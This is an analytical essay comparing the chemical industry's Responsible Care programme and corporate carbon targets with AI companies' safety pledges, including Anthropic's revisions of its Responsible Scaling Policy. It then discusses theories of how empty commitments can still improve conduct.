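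This is less surprising given what the auditors do. According to the American Chemistry Council, they check that a company has a management system for continual improvement, and the company renews its certificate every three years. A company can presumably have an excellent system on paper and still emit as much as before. King and Lenox had also wanted the outsiders to be able to impose penalties. Their model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But there were few nuclear companies and they hardly competed with one another, so they could probably police themselves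 more easily.

The chemical industry has a much more positive account of its record. Montes de Oca (2024), in *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before*, a press release from the American Chemistry Council, reports these changes over five years:

- The most serious class of process safety events, such as leaks and explosions, fell by 19 per cent.
- The injury rate among employees fell by 17 per cent.
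- Emissions of sulphur oxides fell by 45 per cent and of nitrogen oxides by 19 per cent.
- Greenhouse gas emissions fell by 14 per cent relative to production.

The press release also describes members as three times safer than the chemical business overall. These figures may well be accurate, and people who live near the plants have reason to welcome them. But they don't show that Responsible Care caused the improvement. The five-year reductions have no comparison group, and emissions had also fallen sharply among non-members in the 1990s. The injury rates are compared with the wider industry's, but without correcting for the fact that members tend to be large companies, which may have been safer all along.

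### Carbon targets that ended in 2020

A carbon target is more precise than any pledge in the Responsible Care codes because it usually gives an amount and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies whose emissions reduction targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) missed their targets. Another 320 (31 per cent) let their targets disappear, so outsiders never learned the outcome.

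Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its climate target for that year in its financial statements. By then, the company had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The other 633 companies, or 61 per cent, neither failed nor dropped their targets. That is a better record than cynics might expect, but it doesn't show that the targets led companies to cut emissions. Companies choose their own targets, and a cautious company will promise what it already expects to achieve. Emissions targets were also unusually easy to meet in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded aircraft and closed factories.

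More worryingly, the media reported the failure of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant stock market reaction to the failures, and no significant change in the tone of media coverage, the companies' environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet the same companies' media coverage and environmental scores had improved significantly when they announced their targets.

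In the model of hypocrisy described earlier, a false signal is worth sending unless the probability of exposure multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If press coverage were the only way a failure could become known, the probability here would be 3 in 88, and the penalty would have to be more than about 29 times the gain from announcing the target to deter a false announcement. The researchers detected no penalty. A company that never intended to meet its target could therefore have received credit for announcing it at almost no risk.

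Missing a target openly may be worse for a company than letting it vanish, since journalists can write about a reported failure. More than three times as many companies let their targets disappear as missed them. Some perhaps had innocent reasons, such as a merger or a stricter new target. But a company that honestly changes its mind has to say so, and companies rarely fail to announce new targets.

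### Targets that are still running

Most large American companies now have targets for 2030 or later. Tonello, in *Emission Impossible*, summarises a 2026 report by the Conference Board, a business research group, on how these are going. In 2025, 84 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target. Many of those with targets reported that their emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021:

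| Type of emissions | What it covers | Companies with a target whose emissions were flat or rising |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Direct emissions, for instance from a company's own vehicles and factories | 58% |
| Scope 2 | Emissions from producing the electricity, heating and cooling that a company buys | 40% |
| Scope 3 | All other emissions by suppliers, customers and others in the value chain | 62% |

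As Tonello says, this doesn't prove that the companies will miss their targets. A company might build a cleaner factory in 2028 and cut its emissions all at once. King and Lenox noticed the same pattern in chemical plants, where emissions often stayed level for years and then dropped when a company installed new equipment. The starting year also matters, because many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. Even so, companies can't postpone their cuts much longer if they are to meet a 2030 target.

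Some companies have made large reductions. 3M reported that its direct emissions fell by 58 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and AT&T reported a 48 per cent fall. Reductions have been most widespread in emissions from purchased electricity. For the median S&P 500 company, these fell by about 39 per cent when calculated from the local grid's average emissions, and by about 59 per cent when calculated from the company's own electricity contracts and certificates. Much of the larger fall reflects the accounting method. Nvidia and T-Mobile, for example, reported zero emissions from electricity on the contract-based measure in 2025, although they drew power from grids that produced substantial emissions.

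Selection effects can also affect these figures. Median direct emissions fell by 41 per cent across the Russell 3000, a much broader index than the S&P 500, where they barely changed. But if smaller companies have started to report their emissions, the Russell 3000 median would fall even if no company had cut anything. The larger fall therefore does not show that companies do better without a target, even though only 34 per cent of Russell 3000 companies disclose one.

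### What broken pledges say about intentions

It isn't clear that many chemical companies broke their pledge. They had promised to adopt the codes and keep reducing waste, without saying by how much, and a plant could emit more toxic pollution than its competitors while meeting the literal requirements of the pollution code. The public probably understood the pledge as a promise of cleaner plants. Most members didn't deliver cleaner plants, but the wording lets a company deny that it promised them.

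Carbon targets are specific enough to break, but a broken target is by itself weak evidence of whether the company meant it. In the 2020 data, 39 per cent of companies either failed or let their targets disappear. That could happen if every company was sincere and had a 39 per cent chance of falling short, or if 39 per cent never intended to try and all the others succeeded. Meeting a target is no better as evidence, since a pandemic or a cleaner local grid may be the reason the company met it.

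Delmas and Burbano list several causes of greenwashing that don't involve a plan to deceive. Managers are too optimistic, give too much weight to the near future, and make promises without thinking about what those promises will later require. Departments also communicate badly, so a marketing team may describe progress that the engineers know isn't happening. These are weaker excuses for a company that could easily have asked its engineers, or that has made the same mistake for years.

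Evidence from when a company makes or repeats its pledge is more useful for judging its sincerity than the eventual outcome. In the Conference Board's polling, only 24 per cent of corporate sustainability executives were confident about most of their company's climate targets, while most thought some were on track and others uncertain. Fifty-five per cent expected that cost or competition for capital might lead their company to adjust or delay its targets. Many of these executives may sincerely want to succeed. But if a company privately expects to drop a target when money gets tight, and publishes it without saying so, it gives the public more assurance than it has itself.

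The quality of a company's plans is also informative. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examined 20 multinational companies in depth and rated none of their climate strategies as having "reasonable" or "high" integrity. H&M, Stellantis and Apple were among the few to reach "moderate". The institute, a climate research group, applies a demanding test of whether companies are changing their business fast enough to help limit warming to 1.5°C. A company could fully intend to meet a weak target and still get a poor rating. A poor rating is more damaging to a company that has told the public its plans are in line with that limit.

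Internal documents can come closer to settling the question. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel, who used previously confidential papers from the chemical association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If he is right, that is strong evidence about why the association created the programme, but weaker evidence about the 130 companies that were members in 1990, each of which had its own managers and reasons for signing. A company can also join a programme to avoid regulation and still intend to meet its requirements, particularly if they are as light as Responsible Care's were.

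## The record of AI companies' safety and ethics commitments

AI companies have made public commitments much like those of chemical companies and airlines. In July 2023, seven of them made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and nine more companies signed over the following year. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar policies. The record covers only a few years, and much of what the companies do is secret. But many signatories have published little evidence that they kept their commitments, and some of the companies with the strictest pledges have since weakened them.

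### Commitments to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the commitments with what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. The companies had promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

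The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
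| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, but the others had had at least 15 months.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company might have excellent security but say little about it to avoid helping thieves.

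A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when a company that kept the promise would probably have published something about it. If 70 per cent of companies protect their weights as promised, but only half of those publish any details, a company that has published nothing still has a 54 per cent chance of keeping its promise. Companies have more reason to publicise rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. If 70 per cent of companies offer rewards and 95 per cent of those advertise them, a company with no public evidence of a reward has only about a 10 per cent chance of offering one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewards, which is probably stronger evidence of broken promises than the lower average score for security.

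Some scores are too generous. The commitment to label AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Other scores may be too harsh. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights doesn't suit them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could argue that it had promised very little.

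The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be the same selection effect that made Responsible Care hard to assess. They didn't test whether signing changed any company's behaviour. They recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, and specify what they changed.

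All this is weak evidence of insincerity. For example, the companies promised to work on "advancing privacy", and a director could sincerely mean almost anything by that. But none of the 16 companies earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI, and secrecy can't explain that. Either the companies neglected a promise that was easy to keep, or the researchers interpreted it more strictly than the companies had.

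### Grades for nine companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades, and these are the overall results and those for two of the areas:

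| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" concerns whether a company is prepared to keep control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. Nobody got above a D+.

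The institute isn't a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral, which lets customers download and modify its models, told Axios that the index penalises this approach. Mistral was also one of four companies that didn't answer the survey, and a company that discloses little will tend to get a low grade.

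The grades also measure conduct against the reviewers' standards rather than each company's own promises, so an F may be a good reason to worry about a company but not to call it insincere. Mistral and DeepSeek had made fewer promises they could break because they had published no full safety framework. In Delmas and Burbano's terms, they are closer to "silent brown" companies than to greenwashers.

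The index found, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". These four companies also received the highest grades. The two findings are compatible, because only companies that had made such pledges could weaken or drop them.

The Future of Life Institute also examined who has the power to stop a dangerous model. It recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A pledge to stop is hard to rely on if the people who want to launch the product can decide that it doesn't apply.

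Readers can check the institute's findings about weakened pledges by comparing the old and new policies, whether or not they share its views. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company keeps a public list of them.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping terrorists make weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each higher level required stricter security and safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

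Several details suggest that Anthropic had thought about what a pause would involve. It planned to test models each time it quadrupled the effective computing power used in training, and to design the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to appoint an officer to oversee the policy. In a footnote, it added that dangerous models from other companies wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

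The policy also allowed Anthropic's board to revise it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic expected most revisions to be "incremental", but it foresaw loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic told the British government in a submission, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect". Zvi quotes a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

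Over the next two and a half years, the company made a series of changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaced fixed tests and safety margins with more general requirements. |
| March 2025 | It dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. |
| May 2025 | It decided that its third-level security needn't stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model. |
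| February 2026 | It rewrote the policy and withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. |

Anthropic publicly recorded and explained all of these changes. In May 2025, for instance, it argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't add much to the risk. But that same month, it first had to apply third-level protections to a model. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required it. A company may be right to relax a standard just as it takes effect, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious.

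By version 2 of the policy, the exception for competitors had also become much wider than the emergency foreseen in 2023. According to Zvi, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that AI had become dangerous.

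### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until it has matched them. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless or secretive rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

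Besides the argument that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
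- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to make everyone stop.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state-backed hackers.

The company could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for that.

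Anthropic's reasons are less convincing as excuses for the original promise. It had designed its early tests to trigger too soon rather than too late because it expected uncertainty, and when it couldn't rule out the danger in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it didn't stop Anthropic from acting itself. The third reason is a weak excuse too, because a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready already covers the case where they turn out to be too difficult.

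Karnofsky gives a further reason, perhaps the best one. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost to the company. He says he felt great pressure to conclude that models weren't that capable, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation. This is a real danger of strict pledges when the company assesses itself. Anthropic could also have reduced the temptation by having outsiders do the assessment, though Karnofsky points out that suitable reviewers are hard to find, since many have ties to Anthropic's staff.

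Some observers suspected other motives. Futurism, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic announced the change on the day its chief executive met the US defence secretary, who was threatening to cut the company off unless it loosened its restrictions on military use. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because that dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, not pauses in training, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the new policy since February 2025. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* a simpler commercial and moral explanation, which Futurism quotes. He said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

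### A broken promise, an honest revision or earlier insincerity

When Anthropic withdrew the pledge, it said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals carried on, hadn't yet arisen. A promise can be broken before it falls due, although one could argue that Anthropic hadn't broken anything because it hadn't yet faced that situation. Someone who promises on Monday to drive you to hospital on Friday, and tells you on Wednesday that he won't, has already gone back on his word. Contract law treats such cases as "anticipatory breach". Early notice is much better than none, because you can look for another driver, but it doesn't release him from his promise.

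Anthropic's best defence is that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it had also encouraged people to treat the policy as firm. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Zvi quotes at length, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that the conditions would never change. That is a fair reading of a few of his words but not of the conversation, where he was answering someone who doubted that Anthropic would really stop.

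Anthropic also made the change honestly. It announced and explained the change before a dangerous model was ready for release. Its explanation meets Hormio's condition that an organisation may reverse itself if it gives a coherent rationale. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Even Habryka thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it, but he objects to the idea that being right now excuses the earlier promise.

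The two descriptions are compatible. Anthropic broke a promise to the people it had assured, and it did so fairly openly, for reasons many of them find plausible.

It is much harder to show that the promise was insincere in 2023. The company spent money and effort on it. Anthropic developed new filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its own third-level standard, and Karnofsky doubts that it would have made them as robust otherwise. He also says that he never regarded a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies, and doesn't believe that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own. But he didn't join Anthropic full-time until January 2025, so his opinion tells us little about what the directors intended when they approved the first version.

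A likelier explanation is that they meant to pause but hadn't thought through what it would involve. They may have expected a few months of extra security work, with governments soon imposing the same rules on everyone. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged what the environment would be like. If the directors never considered what they would do without government action, they failed Liberman's test of having a realistic view of their own abilities. Being careless about such a serious promise is bad, but it isn't a plan to deceive.

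Anthropic's leaders may have stopped meaning the commitment before they changed the policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then, Karnofsky had been arguing for three months that the company should give up its unilateral commitments. If the leaders were still undecided, they were sincere but should have disclosed their doubts. If they had already decided not to pause alone, they were repeating a promise they no longer meant. Karnofsky describes the process as long and effortful, which suggests that the decision took time, but only internal records could show when they made it.

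The new policy requires less trust in one respect, since Anthropic now calls most of its plans goals and promises to report on its progress. But Zvi complains that it contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Anthropic also revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so anyone relying on it has to check which version is in force.

### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons ban

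In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

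The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI could argue that it had until 2027 to deliver and that other teams had taken over the work. Still, a company that means to give a team a large budget doesn't usually refuse its requests and then close it within a year. This looks worse for OpenAI than the withdrawal of the pause pledge does for Anthropic, because a company knows how much computing power it has allocated, while it is hard to judge whether a model is dangerous. Outsiders can't tell from the available evidence whether OpenAI's leaders never intended to deliver or found other uses for the chips once demand for their products surged.

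In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles that included a list of uses it wouldn't pursue, among them weapons. It also decided not to renew the Pentagon contract, which made the promise more credible because it cost the company business. In February 2025, Google removed the list. It explained the change by saying that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

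Nothing here suggests that Google was insincere in 2018. It gave up a contract, kept the ban for almost seven years and then dropped it publicly. But the ban had no expiry date, and an engineer who joined because of it could reasonably complain. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also retreated from bans on military uses. When several competitors change their principles in the same direction at about the same time, a shared commercial and political incentive is a better explanation than each company independently changing its moral views.

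### Ethics offices without power

A company can also make a commitment by setting up an office. On 26 March 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles. It dissolved the council nine days later, after criticism over the choice of members.

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) uses Google's AI ethics council as an example of a symbolic ethics office, one that advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. The members were volunteers, would have met four times a year, and could only give advice that Google's engineers were free to ignore. They may all have been serious about ethics, but the weakness was in how the council was set up, so better members wouldn't have fixed it.

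Biddle and colleagues use a theory of power from research on organisations to tell symbolic offices from real ones. An office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is central to the work of other departments. A quick way to apply the theory is to ask what would happen if the office closed tomorrow. The office has power if engineers would have to postpone a launch because nobody else could assess the model, but not if they wouldn't notice the closure.

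Outsiders can partly apply this test without knowing what anyone intends. But a safety office with the power to delay any product might use it mainly to protect the company from embarrassment. An office can also lose its power, as OpenAI's team did, so the test needs repeating. Job titles and official language are even less informative. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted the words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that only 16 mentioned ethics in any form. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title contained it. By contrast, the company used "safe" and related words 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues worry that talk of safety and risk leaves out questions of justice. They may be right, but word counts can't establish whether a company treats people fairly or makes anything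 safer.

### How AI pledges compare with environmental ones

In *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022), Peter Seele and Mario Schultz build on the concept of greenwashing to describe "machinewashing", which is misleading behaviour about the ethics of AI systems. Companies can do this through words, images, omissions or the workings of an algorithm. Seele and Schultz think machinewashing goes beyond greenwashing because companies may also use it to prevent stricter regulation. But if Givel is right that the chemical industry created Responsible Care for the same purpose, this hardly distinguishes machinewashing from greenwashing.

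Much of the analogy with older industries holds. Outsiders know far less than a company does about leaks from its factory or the security of its model's weights. Chemical companies assessed their own progress under Responsible Care, and AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both industries have also made vague promises, such as "ongoing reduction of wastes" and "advancing AI safety research", that a company can keep by doing very little. The analogy is weaker for media coverage, since journalists neglected missed carbon targets but widely reported Anthropic's change of policy. But Anthropic announced its change, and a company that quietly let a pledge lapse might get much less attention.

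The largest difference from other industries' commitments is that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these policies describe, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began after the Bhopal disaster, and King and Lenox could measure its results because American factories had to report their emissions. Nobody can count averted AI catastrophes. If a company drops a safeguard and nothing happens, the safeguard may have been useless or the company may have been lucky. Experts who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the company did anything wrong. Such disagreement is much less common when a company misses a carbon target.

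Competition affects AI companies' pledges differently from polluters' pledges. A chemical company that cleans up when its rivals don't may lose money, but the air is normally somewhat cleaner. If an AI company pauses while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer, and could be more dangerous if Anthropic's argument is right. This gives AI companies a moral excuse, rarely available to polluters, for breaking their pledges, and every company in the race can use it at once by pointing to the others.

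Unlike most chemical companies, some AI companies were started by people who feared the technology they would be developing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it had lost its focus on safety, and the leaders of several AI companies have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. The founders took this view before there was much money in it, so it is unlikely that they are all pretending. A cynic might still say that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are and help to recruit idealistic staff. Habryka, in a comment that Zvi quotes, says that Anthropic's employees benefited greatly from presenting its policy as binding, since this made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI.

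Their fear makes it easier to believe that they meant their pledges, and harder to excuse a broken pledge on the ground that they didn't understand the danger. But it doesn't make the pledges much more reliable. Someone who promised to stop because he sincerely fears AI may break that promise out of the same fear, if he thinks his rivals are more reckless than he is and concludes that he has a duty to stay ahead of them.

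## How an empty commitment can do good

Directors who never meant to keep a safety pledge may end up keeping it because staff threaten to resign or journalists start asking about it. Scholars have described several ways empty commitments can improve conduct. Most of their evidence comes from governments, consumer companies and student volunteers. Many of these speakers believed at least part of what they said, so the same pressure may not work on cynical ones.

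### Having to give public-spirited reasons

Anyone who argues for a policy in public has to offer reasons that other people could accept. The philosopher Jon Elster calls the effect of this "the civilising force of hypocrisy". In *The Market and the Forum*, he traces the idea to two premises he finds in theories of democracy associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

The first premise is that some arguments don't work in public. A speaker can't defend a proposal just by saying it is good for him, so he has to appeal to the common good. As Elster says, this requirement only guarantees lip service. The second, psychological premise is that people who keep paying lip service to the common good eventually start to care about it, much as Blaise Pascal thought that unbelievers who practiced religious rituals would come to believe.

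In later work, Elster described a pressure that constrains speakers even if their motives don't change. A speaker who invokes a principle when it suits him looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it doesn't. Suppose an AI company argues that its rivals should admit outside testers because public safety matters more than trade secrets. If legislators later propose the same rule for everyone, the company can't easily object that it needs to protect its own trade secrets. Elster also noticed that listeners become suspicious when a principle fits the speaker's interests too perfectly. A company that lobbies for safety rules will be more convincing if the rules would burden it too, so even a cynical lobbyist has a reason to accept some burden.

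Elster drew much of his evidence from the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions in the late eighteenth century. Records of debates can show that delegates presented their interests as principles, but it is much harder to use those records to show that a delegate voted differently because of a principle he had invoked a month earlier.

Elster is sympathetic to the theory but raises several problems. One obvious explanation for the second premise is that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said because inconsistency is uncomfortable. He thinks this is a dangerous argument for admirers of rational debate to use, since a preference adopted to relieve discomfort is hardly one's own. He also worries that mostly privileged people will have time for long public discussions, and that some will take part because they want power.

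Companies raise two further problems. First, a company's spokesperson often does not make its decisions, so years of lip service may convert only the spokesperson. Second, a company can find public-spirited reasons for almost any position. It can move from "we must stop because the model is dangerous" to "we must continue because our rivals are less careful" while still appealing to the common good. The demand for consistency therefore constrains a company only if it has said something definite enough to contradict.

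### Talking ahead of practice

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, doubts that talk leads to action. In his view, hypocrisy is a normal way for organisations to cope when they can't meet every demand made on them. They satisfy some people with words and others with deeds. If a company sets up a council for gender equality, for example, everyone feels reassured that somebody is dealing with the problem, and the company can postpone doing anything about it. On this account, talking about a goal makes an organisation less likely to act on it.

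Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, accept that this happens but think Brunsson looks at too short a period. They defend aspirational talk, meaning statements of ideals that an organisation doesn't yet live up to. Organisations often start talking about a goal before they know much about it, and the talk draws attention to it, attracts critics and gives staff something to work towards. They describe four ways in which organisations handle the gap between their words and their conduct over time, two of which concern the future and two the past:

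| | What the organisation does | Example | How this might improve its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | It describes itself as better than it is. | BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" while its business remained oil and gas. | Staff and critics demand that it catch up with its words. |
| Deferment | It delays action but keeps the goal. | Critics of a Nike campaign for equality pointed to unequal pay at the company. Nike gave grants to communities and promised to review its pay policies. | By keeping the goal, it admits what it ought to do, so critics can ask for reasons and a new date. |
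| Evasion | It distances itself from its past. | Banks accused of helping clients avoid tax stress that they stopped years ago. | It shows that it cares about its reputation, which gives critics some leverage. |
| Re-narration | It retells its past in a flattering way. | Nestlé, under attack in 2010 over palm oil and deforestation, said it shared its critics' concern. | Critics can compare the story with the record and demand that the company live up to it. |

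The last column lists possibilities, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. They think aspirations improve conduct only when outsiders and staff take them seriously and apply the right amount of pressure. As an example of failure, they note that several chocolate makers, including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé, have declared their support for ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depends on child labour.

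Their positive evidence is mainly case studies. In one, Sharon Livesey and Julie Graham found that Shell's talk of sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to revise some of its practices. Such cases show that talk can lead to action, but not how often it does. Companies can also reverse the changes. BP announced in 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on renewable energy, about 25 years after it adopted its slogan.

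It is also hard to tell how much an empty commitment contributes. If a company improves because campaigners boycott it, the boycott might have worked without the commitment. The best reply is that once a company has said it should protect the climate, campaigners don't have to persuade it of that and can go straight to asking why it doesn't.

Responsible Care gives some support to both sides, since it seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost the companies more than pollution did, which suggests that talk is most useful when someone inside the company already has a motive to act and needs a justification for spending the money.

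The person who acts on an empty commitment is often an employee. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, 2022) studied a cosmetics company that had won awards as a pioneer of sustainability. High aspirations can motivate employees to help put them into practice. But they also raised employees' moral expectations, so employees could come to see the company as hypocritical when it fell short. Employees didn't condemn every gap between words and deeds. Whether they saw hypocrisy depended on how they morally judged the gap.

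An AI company that recruits people by talking about safety takes the same risk. The employees most likely to insist that it keep its pledge are also the most likely to feel betrayed when it doesn't. If they stay and protest, the pledge may still do some good. If they resign one by one, or stop caring, the company loses the people who would have pressed it to keep its word.

### Rhetorical entrapment in the European Union

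Other people can also trap speakers by holding them to what they said. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig developed this idea to explain why the European Union admitted the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

In the early 1990s, most EU governments would have preferred to give these countries trade agreements without membership. New members would be poor, compete for farm subsidies and regional aid, and get votes. The applicants had little to bargain with. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of them and started detailed negotiations with five. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* explains that theories based on national interests and bargaining power don't account for this result well.

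His explanation is what he calls rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on a community's own values. It works roughly as follows:

1. Members of a community publicly describe it in terms of certain values. Western European governments had said for decades that their project was open to all of Europe's democracies.
2. People with something to gain quote those values. The applicants, and the few EU governments that wanted them to join, argued that refusing new democracies would betray everything the EU stood for.
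3. The reluctant governments can't openly reject the argument without damaging their own credibility, so they give way, or at least stop objecting.

These steps don't require anyone to be sincere. The applicants may have wanted subsidies, and the reluctant governments may never have cared about a united Europe. It helped that the original promise was easy to make. While the Soviet Union controlled Poland and Hungary, Western governments could welcome them in speeches without any risk that they would apply. An AI company is in a similar position when it pledges to stop at a danger threshold that it doesn't expect to reach for years.

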